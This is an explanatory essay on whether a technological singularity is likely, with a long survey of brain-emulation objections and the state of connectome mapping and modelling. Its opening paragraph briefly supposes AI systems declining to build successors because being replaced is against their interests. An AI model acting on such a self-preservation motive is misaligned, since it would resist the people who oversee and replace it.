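Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to a singularity were motivational. People might lose interest in building AI systems more intelligent than themselves, or governments might forbid it. The systems might also decline to build successors, perhaps because people had designed them that way, or because they saw that being replaced was not in their interests. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to stop such research, since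 doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop these systems first.

Chalmers thinks one system determined to create more intelligent successors may be enough to overcome this obstacle if it is the first system more intelligent than any human. If it comes later, others may already be able to stop it. The obstacle became a practical matter in 2026, when, according to Smith, people in San Francisco were debating whether to slow AI development to prevent an intelligence explosion.

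The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued against a singularity by borrowing Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. If singularities are likely, he reasoned, one has probably happened already, and superintelligent beings are simulating us. They would then probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run most of their simulations without watching them and would have ways to contain any danger. Prinz also mentioned that disease, environmental destruction or weapons could end civilisation before a singularity. Chalmers left those possibilities open, because he argued only that superintelligence will come if nothing of the kind prevents it.

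### What researchers think of the argument

The 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper give a rough picture of opinion in 2012. By his count, about four called a singularity likely, eleven or so leaned that way or discussed the idea sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it. But people who write about the singularity are hardly a representative sample.

In a survey reported in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences to assess an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of those who answered, 12 per cent thought it "quite likely" that the argument was broadly correct, 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent about as likely as not, 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely".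 When a much larger survey repeated the question in 2023, a majority gave the argument at least an even chance. The 2023 survey predates the advances of the following three years. The question also concerned the pace of technology after automation, so agreeing with the argument did not amount to forecasting superintelligence.

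## Whether a brain could be emulated in principle

Most of the sceptics discussed so far question predictions about what would happen after machines reached the human level. Other critics dispute that an emulated brain would reach that level at all. Some deny that the brain works like a machine, or at least like a computer. Others deny that a copy would have a mind, or doubt that a model could leave out enough of the brain's detail to be usable. Better scanning alone would not answer these objections, because they concern what is possible in principle.

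### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He showed how to construct, for any such system S, a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved G, S would contradict itself. So if S is consistent, it cannot prove G, which makes G true.

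The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this result to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that this sentence is true.
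4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent names any machine and Lucas finds something it cannot do.

Philosophers have raised many objections, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. The most damaging seems to be that step 3 requires the person to know that the machine is consistent. Mathematicians have good reason to trust the usual axioms of arithmetic. But a formal system that captured everything one mathematician could ever assert might be as complicated as her brain, and she would have no way to tell whether it was consistent. She could prove only that its Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can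 prove that conditional too.

Lucas saw part of this difficulty. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He added that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all. This may justify their trust in their own reasoning, but it doesn't help them check the consistency of a vast formal system that they wouldn't recognise as a description of themselves.

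Even if the argument worked, it would hardly affect the singularity. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question they could not answer "niggling". He wanted to know whether minds and machines are the same, but a singularity requires only that machines become better at things like science and engineering. He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction might stop being predictable from its parts, answer Gödel's question correctly and have a mind of its own, though he would have refused to call it a machine. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), he described his original aim as showing that minds are not Turing machines, which does not rule out people building something else that thinks.

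### Brains that no ordinary computer could imitate

The physicist Roger Penrose also argues from Gödel's theorem, and concludes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. One proposal places these processes in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that quantum effects are important to intelligence. They cite estimates that the quantum states involved would break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate, though supporters think something in the cell may protect these states.

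Chalmers replies, without relying on this evidence, that Penrose still thinks of the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build an artificial system that uses the same quantum processes. The argument for a singularity does not require AI to run on a classical computer, or to be a computer at all.

This reply leaves human-level AI possible, but it gives up much of what made emulation attractive. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain contains about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored a single quantum bit, no classical computer could physically hold a full description of their joint state. A quantum computer might, but it can compute only what an ordinary computer could given unlimited time, so it would still fall short if Penrose is right that the process follows no algorithm. Current ideas for scanning brains would also miss the quantum states. Builders might therefore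 end up with an artificial brain that they could not save, copy or speed up as they could a program, and Hanson's economy of copies depends on being able to do those things.

A lesser objection is that brain signals vary continuously, whereas digital computers store numbers in steps. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that the steps only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. In recordings of the electrical field around neurons, the signal commonly varies by millivolts, and the background noise is tens of microvolts. A range of five millivolts contains 500 steps of ten microvolts, which a nine-bit number can represent because it has 512 possible values. Small errors can still grow, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and an emulation would soon diverge from what the original brain would have done. But the original brain would also have behaved differently if its noise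 had been slightly different.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people do not think by applying rules to symbols, as the AI programs of his day did. A skilled cyclist, for instance, could not write down the rules she steers by. Chalmers answers that the brain may still be mechanical, with skills that come from the combined activity of many simple units. An emulation would contain rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs, but none for riding a bicycle. Dreyfus's objection therefore applies to AI that programmers write by hand, but hardly at all to emulation.

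Dualism, the view that the mind is at least partly non-physical, is harder to dismiss. Many forms of it do not rule out emulation. If a non-physical consciousness accompanies brain activity without affecting it, a system that copies the activity will behave the same way with or without that consciousness. The objection works only in a strong form, associated with Descartes, in which something non-physical changes what the brain does and nothing artificial could reproduce its influence. Chalmers sees little evidence for this form but does not consider the matter "entirely settled".

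If emulations kept failing for no discernible reason, that might be evidence for strong dualism. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest that it might be evidence that brains compute more than a Turing machine can. But such failures would be hard to interpret, because a model that left out some important piece of biology would fail too.

### Whether a copy would understand anything

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the book's instructions for matching and copying symbols, and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, without understanding them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He extended the example to brain emulation by having the man operate a system of water pipes and valves that copies the firing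 of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man still understands no Chinese. A common reply is that the whole system understands, even though the man, who is only one part of it, does not.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. Nobody could build it, because even with only ten possible remarks at each of 100 turns, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the example suggests that a system could talk intelligently without being intelligent. This challenges Chalmers's use of behaviour to measure intelligence more than it challenges emulation, which copies the brain's internal processes as well as its output.

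Chalmers disagrees with Searle and Block, but his argument for a singularity does not require him to refute them. A system that produced apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. If engineers passed a request for a faster computer chip into Searle's room and received a working design, they could build the chip and run the next system on it. In his reply to the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, who stressed understanding, Chalmers said that his argument would also work if intelligence meant understanding. But Searle would deny that an emulated brain understands anything, so the argument is safer if intelligence is defined by behaviour.

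The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that only living things, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. The philosopher Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. For Seth, intelligence concerns what a system can do, while consciousness concerns whether being that system feels like anything. His account therefore allows for a highly intelligent system that experiences nothing.

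For intelligence, emulating a brain is more like simulating a calculator than simulating a storm, because a valid proof is still valid if an emulated mathematician produces it. Sceptics of machine consciousness often point out that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. In the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a commenter asked whether a simulated calculator adds numbers, and concluded that simulating a computation performs it.

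But one of Seth's arguments does concern behaviour. In a thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, which is supposed to make it implausible that consciousness disappears along the way. Seth doubts that such parts are possible. He cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, whose examples include nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it, or a simulated version, in more places than Seth considers feasible. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism.

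If these details affect what a person does, a model without them could be less intelligent as well as unconscious. Sandberg and Bostrom are more optimistic. They think that where a signalling molecule spreads quickly and widely, a program could track it on a fairly coarse grid, without calculating its concentration at every point on every cell. So they disagree with Seth about how much detail a model can safely leave out.

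### The right level of detail

A system has scale separation when its large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details at smaller scales. For example, engineers can design a bridge without quantum mechanics. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* gives the example of a program that imitates a Nintendo console, which has to reproduce the console's operations on bits but can ignore the original circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such separation, and Sandberg and Bostrom write that nobody can predict their large-scale motion without simulating the small scales too.

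Modellers hope to replace the chemistry inside each synapse with a simple rule for how strongly one neuron affects the next. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain allows this kind of separation between scales, and say that proof of its absence would show that whole brain emulation is infeasible. They mention that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small causes can have large effects in the brain. A model that tracks every neuron would still include that cause. To show that the separation fails, a critic would need cases in which differences far below the level of the neuron matter in ways that no simple rule can capture.

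Seth gives a reason to expect such cases. Computers have scale separation because engineers designed them that way, but evolution uses whatever works. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. A model of the chip's logic alone would have missed both. But brains have to keep working through fevers, minor injuries and the constant replacement of their molecules, which should favour designs that do not depend on exact details.

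Experiments could help settle how much detail an emulation would need. Seth describes recent measures that compare two predictions of what a system will do next, one based only on its large-scale state and one that also uses the fine detail. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest simulating the same piece of brain at several levels of detail and comparing the results.

If neurons and synapses prove too coarse, a modeller can in principle include more detail, but the cost rises steeply. Sandberg and Bostrom give these estimates for a human brain running at normal speed, where each level from 5 to 9 adds to the one above it:

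| Level | What the model tracks | Storage in terabytes | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that each perform a mental function | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | Unknown |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
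| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | How proteins combine into complexes | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 10 | Every single molecule | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | Unknown | Unknown |

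The last column is roughly the number of things to track, multiplied by the operations each needs per step and the number of steps per second. Level 6, for example, has 10¹⁸ concentrations, each needing about 1,000 operations per step, with 10,000 steps per second. Going from level 4 to level 5 increases storage by only a quarter but computing 10,000-fold.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, compares 10¹⁵ operations per second to the power of one high-end graphics processor of 2023. By that measure, level 4 would need a thousand such processors, level 5 ten million and level 6 ten billion. Level 10 would need 10²⁸, more than any foreseeable industry could make. A slower emulation would need fewer processors, and it would still be human-level AI, since Chalmers does not count speed as part of intelligence. But an emulation that took a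 thousand years to do a year's thinking would not trigger a singularity. Emulation would also need memory and fast communication between chips, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies as the main hardware limits for models on the scale of a mammal's brain.

In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, most participants thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, even if later ones could work at lower levels. The participants were guessing, and all were interested enough in emulation to attend. The question remains open, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call it "strictly empirical".

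An advantage of finer models is that their builders need to understand less about the brain. Physicists know the basic mechanics of molecules well, but nobody has a complete account of what each brain region computes. Copying a brain without understanding it is therefore most realistic at the finest levels, which take the most computing power to simulate. At coarser levels, builders need to know which details they can leave out.

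The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, made a related criticism of its report in *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said the report concentrated on recording the brain's structure and did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out a system's rules, usually by observing how its outputs respond to its inputs. Koene considered this fundamental to the question of how much detail an emulation needs. Even a perfect map of every synapse would not by itself show which features of a synapse affect the signal.

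### Any working brain, or a particular person

How much detail an emulation needs also depends on whether it has to be anyone in particular. Chalmers's argument needs only what Sandberg and Bostrom call a "species generic" emulation, which has normal human abilities but copies nobody in particular. (They treat it as a further, philosophical question whether a copy of a particular person would be the same person.)

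In practice, builders would have a good reason to copy a particular adult. A generic brain with nobody's memories might have to learn to speak, read and do mathematics as a child does, while a copy of a trained engineer would already have her education. Hanson's scenario depends on emulations that can start work soon after they are made.

Even so, the copy would not have to be faithful in every way. If it kept her engineering skills but lost her childhood memories and sense of humour, it might still satisfy her employer, though her family would probably consider it a failure. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that scanning preserved tissue would lose anything the brain held only as ongoing activity, so an emulation would probably lack memories of the period just before the scan. They don't expect this loss to destroy the rest, because people have recovered with their identity intact after extreme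 cold temporarily stopped their brain activity.

It isn't clear how much easier a generic emulation would be to make. John Fiala, another workshop participant, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, and others thought at least level 5. Most participants expected emulation to need those levels anyway. A generic emulation could tolerate more errors in particular memories, but its circuits would still have to work.

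### Which objections would defeat the argument

Strong dualism would defeat the emulation argument if intelligent behaviour required a non-physical influence on the brain that no artificial system could reproduce. It would then also be an objection to human-level AI by any route, though this is harder to believe now that trained systems can do so much intellectual work. If every adequate model of a brain needed more detail than any practical computer could handle, emulation could not trigger a singularity, but machine learning would be unaffected because it does not have to copy neurons. Penrose's theory would rule out emulation on ordinary computers but leave open artificial systems that use the same physics as the brain.

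Even if Lucas and Dreyfus were right about the mind, an emulation could still be intelligent enough for a singularity. The same is true if Searle, Block and Seth are right about understanding and consciousness, although their claims matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation. The most serious open question is how much of the brain's detail an emulation must reproduce, and researchers can start to answer it by modelling small brains and checking where the models go wrong.

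## How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons whose wiring diagram dates from 1986. But researchers have built working models of small brains, and they can record and map far more neurons than they could when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the job into three tasks: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its connections after death, and building a model to test against the recordings. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on these tasks.

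### Recording a living brain

Recordings of real activity help to show how each neuron responds to its inputs, which a connectome alone does not reveal. Modellers can also check the finished model against them. An ideal recording would capture every electrical pulse, or "spike", of every neuron in a freely moving animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method yet captures single spikes in more than 90 per cent of any organism's neurons at once.

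Each recording method trades the number of neurons it covers against how precisely it times their spikes. Electrodes in the brain can time spikes to the millisecond, but they reach a few thousand neurons at most. Calcium imaging reaches many more. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium rises, which happens when a neuron fires, and they film the glow through a microscope. One team filmed about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex this way, but at only two frames a second, which is too slow to separate spikes. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond to a neuron's voltage and can detect single spikes. One recent test, in a single zebrafish larva, covered between 25,000 and 33,000 neurons.

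One way to measure progress in recording is to multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of times each is measured per second, counting at most 200. By roughly this measure, recordings have improved about 100-fold since 2008. The mouse recording made 2 million measurements a second. Measuring all 70 million of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second would require 14 billion measurements a second, 7,000 times as many. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes cannot pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down. Zanichelli and colleagues call imaging every cell in a working mouse brain physically infeasible at present, and they expect nobody will ever record a whole human brain neuron by neuron.

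Even a perfect recording of neural activity might not reveal how a circuit works, because circuits with different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers therefore also need to change the activity themselves. In optogenetics, they modify neurons to respond to light, switch one on and see which others react. Randi and colleagues (2023) used this method to measure signals between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they share no synapse with.

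That result makes it riskier to study the fruit fly by testing only the pairs of neurons that share a synapse, a shortcut that has been proposed to save time. Testing every ordered pair of the fly's 140,000 neurons would take about 20 billion measurements. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs share a synapse, so the shortcut would take some 2 million. But it assumes that the other pairs have little direct effect on each other, which is often untrue, at least in the worm.

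### Mapping the connections

To map a brain, researchers preserve it with chemicals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading. A nerve fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick, and a single tracing error can attach the rest of the fibre to the wrong cell.

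The team that mapped the worm in 1986 traced its neurons with coloured pens on printed images, and the project took 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron, in 2025 dollars, has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion, and the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are also larger and more complicated in shape than a fish larva's, which makes them harder to trace.

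Electron microscopes show little about the molecules at a synapse, such as the receptors that help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. Expansion microscopy may solve this. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells, spreading everything in it apart evenly, and then view coloured labels on particular proteins with an ordinary light microscope. They can also give each neuron a "barcode", a random combination of added proteins. If a section is damaged, software can use the barcodes to match the pieces of a neuron on either side of the damage.

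In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, argues that these advances have made an earlier estimate for the mouse obsolete:

| | Wellcome Trust estimate, 2023 | Schons's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a whole mouse connectome | $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading | About $100 million |
| Time | Up to 17 years | About five years |
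| Method | 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years | Expansion microscopy, barcodes and automatic proofreading |

Schons's figure is between 70 and 210 times lower, and nearly all the saving comes from proofreading. He cites PATHFINDER, a Google tool that can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain of about 450 cubic millimetres would take nearly 7 million hours. The whole budget is about $15 per hour of proofreading, so the estimate can be right only if hardly any of those hours require a person, or if barcodes remove most of the errors first.

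Barcodes are still far from ready for use on a whole mouse brain. The non-profit E11 Bio has used them to make automatic tracing eight times as accurate, but only in about one 45,000th of a mouse brain. The modified viruses that deliver barcodes through the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. The cost of a mouse connectome will probably fall well below the Wellcome figure, but getting it down to $100 million depends on several methods working at a scale that nobody has tried.

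### Turning the data into a model

Most large brain models use a very simple neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage V rises when signals arrive and leaks back towards a resting level:

τ × dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + R × I

Here I is the current arriving from other neurons, R converts that current into a voltage, and τ sets how slowly the neuron's voltage, V, leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes, V drops back, and a signal goes to every neuron it connects to. The size of the signal at each connection depends on that connection's strength, or "weight". Such models are close to level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale.

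Researchers have to measure or guess all these quantities. They rarely have both a wiring diagram and recordings from the same animal, and they do not yet know how to work out a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting every kind of data from small animals first, to learn which details matter and how structure determines function. Modellers could then apply these lessons to mammals, whose brains they can map but not fully record. The plan relies on the rules carrying over from a fish or a fly to a person, which is an open question.

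### The worm, the fish and the fly

The table shows how far the first two tasks have got, mostly as of September 2025:

| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | Activity recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten individuals | About half the neurons, 1.7 times a second |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged several times, proofreading unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, once a second |
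| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | A complete female brain and a complete male brain and nerve cord | Whole brain 28 times a second, too coarsely to separate every neuron |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex (0.2 per cent of the brain), mostly not proofread | About a million neurons, twice a second |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex (less than a millionth of the brain), mostly not proofread | About 100 neurons from one probe, during surgery |

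Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, so the worm is the best test of what a wiring diagram can do without other data. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a model worm that could crawl. But the model's signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so it could not react to its surroundings. Its builders had measurements for only a few of the real worm's ion channels and had to borrow the rest from other species.

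BAAIWorm (2024) connects a model of a worm's neurons to a virtual body with 96 muscles, which senses its surroundings and zigzags towards food. Its builders modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings. They then adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of neurons was correlated roughly as it is in a living worm. When they removed the neurons' branches or the connections between them, the virtual worm moved forward less well, which is some evidence that the model's wiring matters to its behaviour. But the match to real activity is loose. The mean squared error in the correlations is 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The model also leaves out more than half the worm's neurons, and moving towards food is its only behaviour.

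Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity about 20 steps, or 14 seconds, ahead. The group estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. In the terms used here, these networks are simulations, not emulations.

The larval zebrafish is a vertebrate whose transparent brain makes it much easier to film. In one project, modellers used the wiring of about 3,000 neurons from a single fish's brainstem to build a very simple model of how the fish holds its eyes still. It correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varied across groups of neurons in 20 other fish. Another group built a virtual fish, and then a robot, that used vision to hold its place in moving water. Researchers have also filmed over 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while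 it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. Zanichelli and colleagues expected a wiring diagram of that fish within about a year, which would give modellers both structure and function from a single vertebrate brain.

Philip Shiu (another co-author of the 2025 survey) and colleagues built the best-known model of a whole fly brain in 2024. It has over 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses, with a simple rule for every connection:

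weight = W × number of synapses × (+1 if the sending neuron excites, −1 if it inhibits)

Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, W, which is the same throughout the brain. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then activated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies, mainly in the circuits for feeding and grooming. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct.

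Shiu and colleagues' model has only one adjustable number, so they could hardly have forced it to fit. The result is strong evidence that wiring alone determines much of what some circuits do. But the model is silent until someone stimulates some of its neurons, whereas a real brain is always active. Feeding and grooming are also fairly direct responses to a taste or a touch, so a model may predict them well and still fail at behaviour that depends on memory or mood.

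### The fly "upload" of March 2026

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly wandering around a sandpit, cleaning itself and eating. A flickering image of a fly's brain appeared beside it. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Millions of people saw the posts.

Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body that other researchers had built from X-ray scans. The two ran in a loop:

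1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's team picked these by hand. The program turns their activity into an instruction, such as "walk forward", "turn left" or "groom".
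4. Controllers in the body model, already trained to walk and groom, carry out the instruction. This changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

In a living fly, thousands of neurons in the nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord) turn such commands into the movements of six legs. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, and the body model's controllers moved its legs instead. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body model could therefore hide almost any failure in the brain model. The controllers would turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a neat step, and a random number generator could have produced something that looked like a fly. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at any moment. A short program that groomed when there was dust, ate when there was sugar and otherwise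 walked would have made much the same video.

The flickering brain in the video was misleading too. It showed a second model, which a different group had trained to detect motion as a fly's visual system does. That model had little effect on what the virtual fly did. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that anyone claiming an upload should show that activity inside the model matches activity in a real fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular. It also asks whether the model has kept any individual fly's memories.

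Eon conceded much of this in its technical post. It described the visual activity as "somewhat decorative", acknowledged that some links between brain and body were fairly arbitrary, and said the work did not prove that structure alone could reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. It defended the use of command neurons by comparing them to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without modelling the engine. Andregg also defended the word "upload". He told The Verge, "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", and said there were different levels of it.

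Emulation can succeed to different degrees, as Sandberg and Bostrom recognised. But if Eon's fly was a partial upload, so was Shiu's model two years earlier, which would make Eon's announcement much less of an advance than it sounded. Connecting a model of the whole brain to a body it could control was useful engineering. Eon could have tested whether the brain model contributed anything by shuffling its connections at random and running the demonstration again. If the fly had behaved just as well, the wiring diagram would have been irrelevant to its behaviour.

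### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded to Eon with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a network based on the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. Worms have no legs, so their wiring could not have evolved to control legs. The researchers placed an artificial neural network between the worm network and the body and trained it by reinforcement learning, adjusting it to earn more reward for movements that matched those recorded from a real fly. After training, the virtual fly walked, although the worm network had not changed.

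All the learning took place in the artificial network, and the Washington team suggest that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. So when a brain model controls a body through parts trained to produce the right behaviour, that behaviour is very weak evidence that the brain model is correct.

The journal *eLife* published the paper with three reviews. The reviewers agreed with the warning but found gaps in the experiment. The team had not tried a random or shuffled network, so their explanation was still a guess. Worms crawl in a regular wave, and walking is also rhythmic, so the worm network might have provided a useful rhythm. One reviewer asked how the team would have known their model was meaningless if they had put a fly's brain in it by mistake. Another noted that Eon had published no paper or code, so the team had to choose their own task and training method.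 The experiment therefore does not replicate Eon's, in which people chose the links between brain and body by hand.

*The digital sphinx* does not undermine Chalmers's use of behaviour to measure intelligence. But the builders of a human emulation could test only a tiny part of what it might do. For the rest, they would have to trust that it worked in the same way as the person. A few familiar behaviours can't justify that trust, especially if the builders trained the system to produce them. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that combine behaviour with predictions of neural activity and of the effects of interfering with particular neurons. The field has no agreed standard of this kind.

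### Mice, people and the Human Brain Project

No one has a realistic model of a whole mouse brain. The most detailed data come from the cubic millimetre of visual cortex in the table, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before mapping it, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same animal's visual cortex. In 2020 the Allen Institute for Brain Science published a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. Its responses to moving stripes resembled those of real mice, and later experiments confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. But a follow-up study found that the electrical currents in its layers were wrong, and to fix them the modellers had to change its connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

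The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, started before any large map of mammalian cortex existed. Its software placed model neurons in a virtual piece of rat cortex, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the number of synapses looked realistic. The team eventually modelled 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The model reproduced several laboratory results, but critics pointed out that its wiring was realistic only on average and that many other settings might have reproduced the same results.

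In 2009 Markram said that scientists could build an artificial human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made his Human Brain Project one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. The project changed its leadership, shifted its focus to shared data and computing tools, and ended in 2023 without emulating a human brain. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failure, but Zanichelli and colleagues credit its methods with helping later models of the mouse. Both projects tried to model mammalian brains before anyone had a complete, validated model of a worm's brain.

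Researchers have run models with as many neurons as a human brain. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at roughly a hundredth of normal speed. The simulated brain scans closely resembled real ones in the regions that received the input, and fairly well across the cortex. But the model was not a copy of anyone's mind. As Asimov Press explains, the team worked out the wiring from a scan of one author's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells. Each neuron had about 600 synapses on average, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The experiment mostly showed that a supercomputer can handle a network of this size.

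### Models that cannot learn

The connection weights in Shiu's model never change. If the virtual fly tastes something bitter a thousand times, it responds the last time as it did the first, because the activity dies away after each taste and leaves the model unchanged. A network with fixed weights can hold information while its neurons stay active, but it can't store a lasting memory in its connections the way a brain does.

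To learn as a brain does, a model needs a rule for plasticity. A common one depends on which of two neurons fires first, and on the gap t between their spikes:

- If the sending neuron fires first, the weight rises by A × e^(−t/τ).
- If the receiving neuron fires first, the weight falls by B × e^(−t/τ).

A and B set the size of the largest changes. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61 per cent of the largest change, and a gap of 100 milliseconds produces less than 1 per cent. A connection that repeatedly helps make the next neuron fire therefore grows stronger.

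A programmer could add this rule to the fly model in an afternoon, but it might well be wrong. Different synapses may follow different rules, and brains also grow new connections and lose old ones. A wiring diagram captures a dead brain at one moment, so it cannot show how the connections were changing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers still cannot reliably track these changes in living tissue, and there are no substantial data on plasticity in larval zebrafish.

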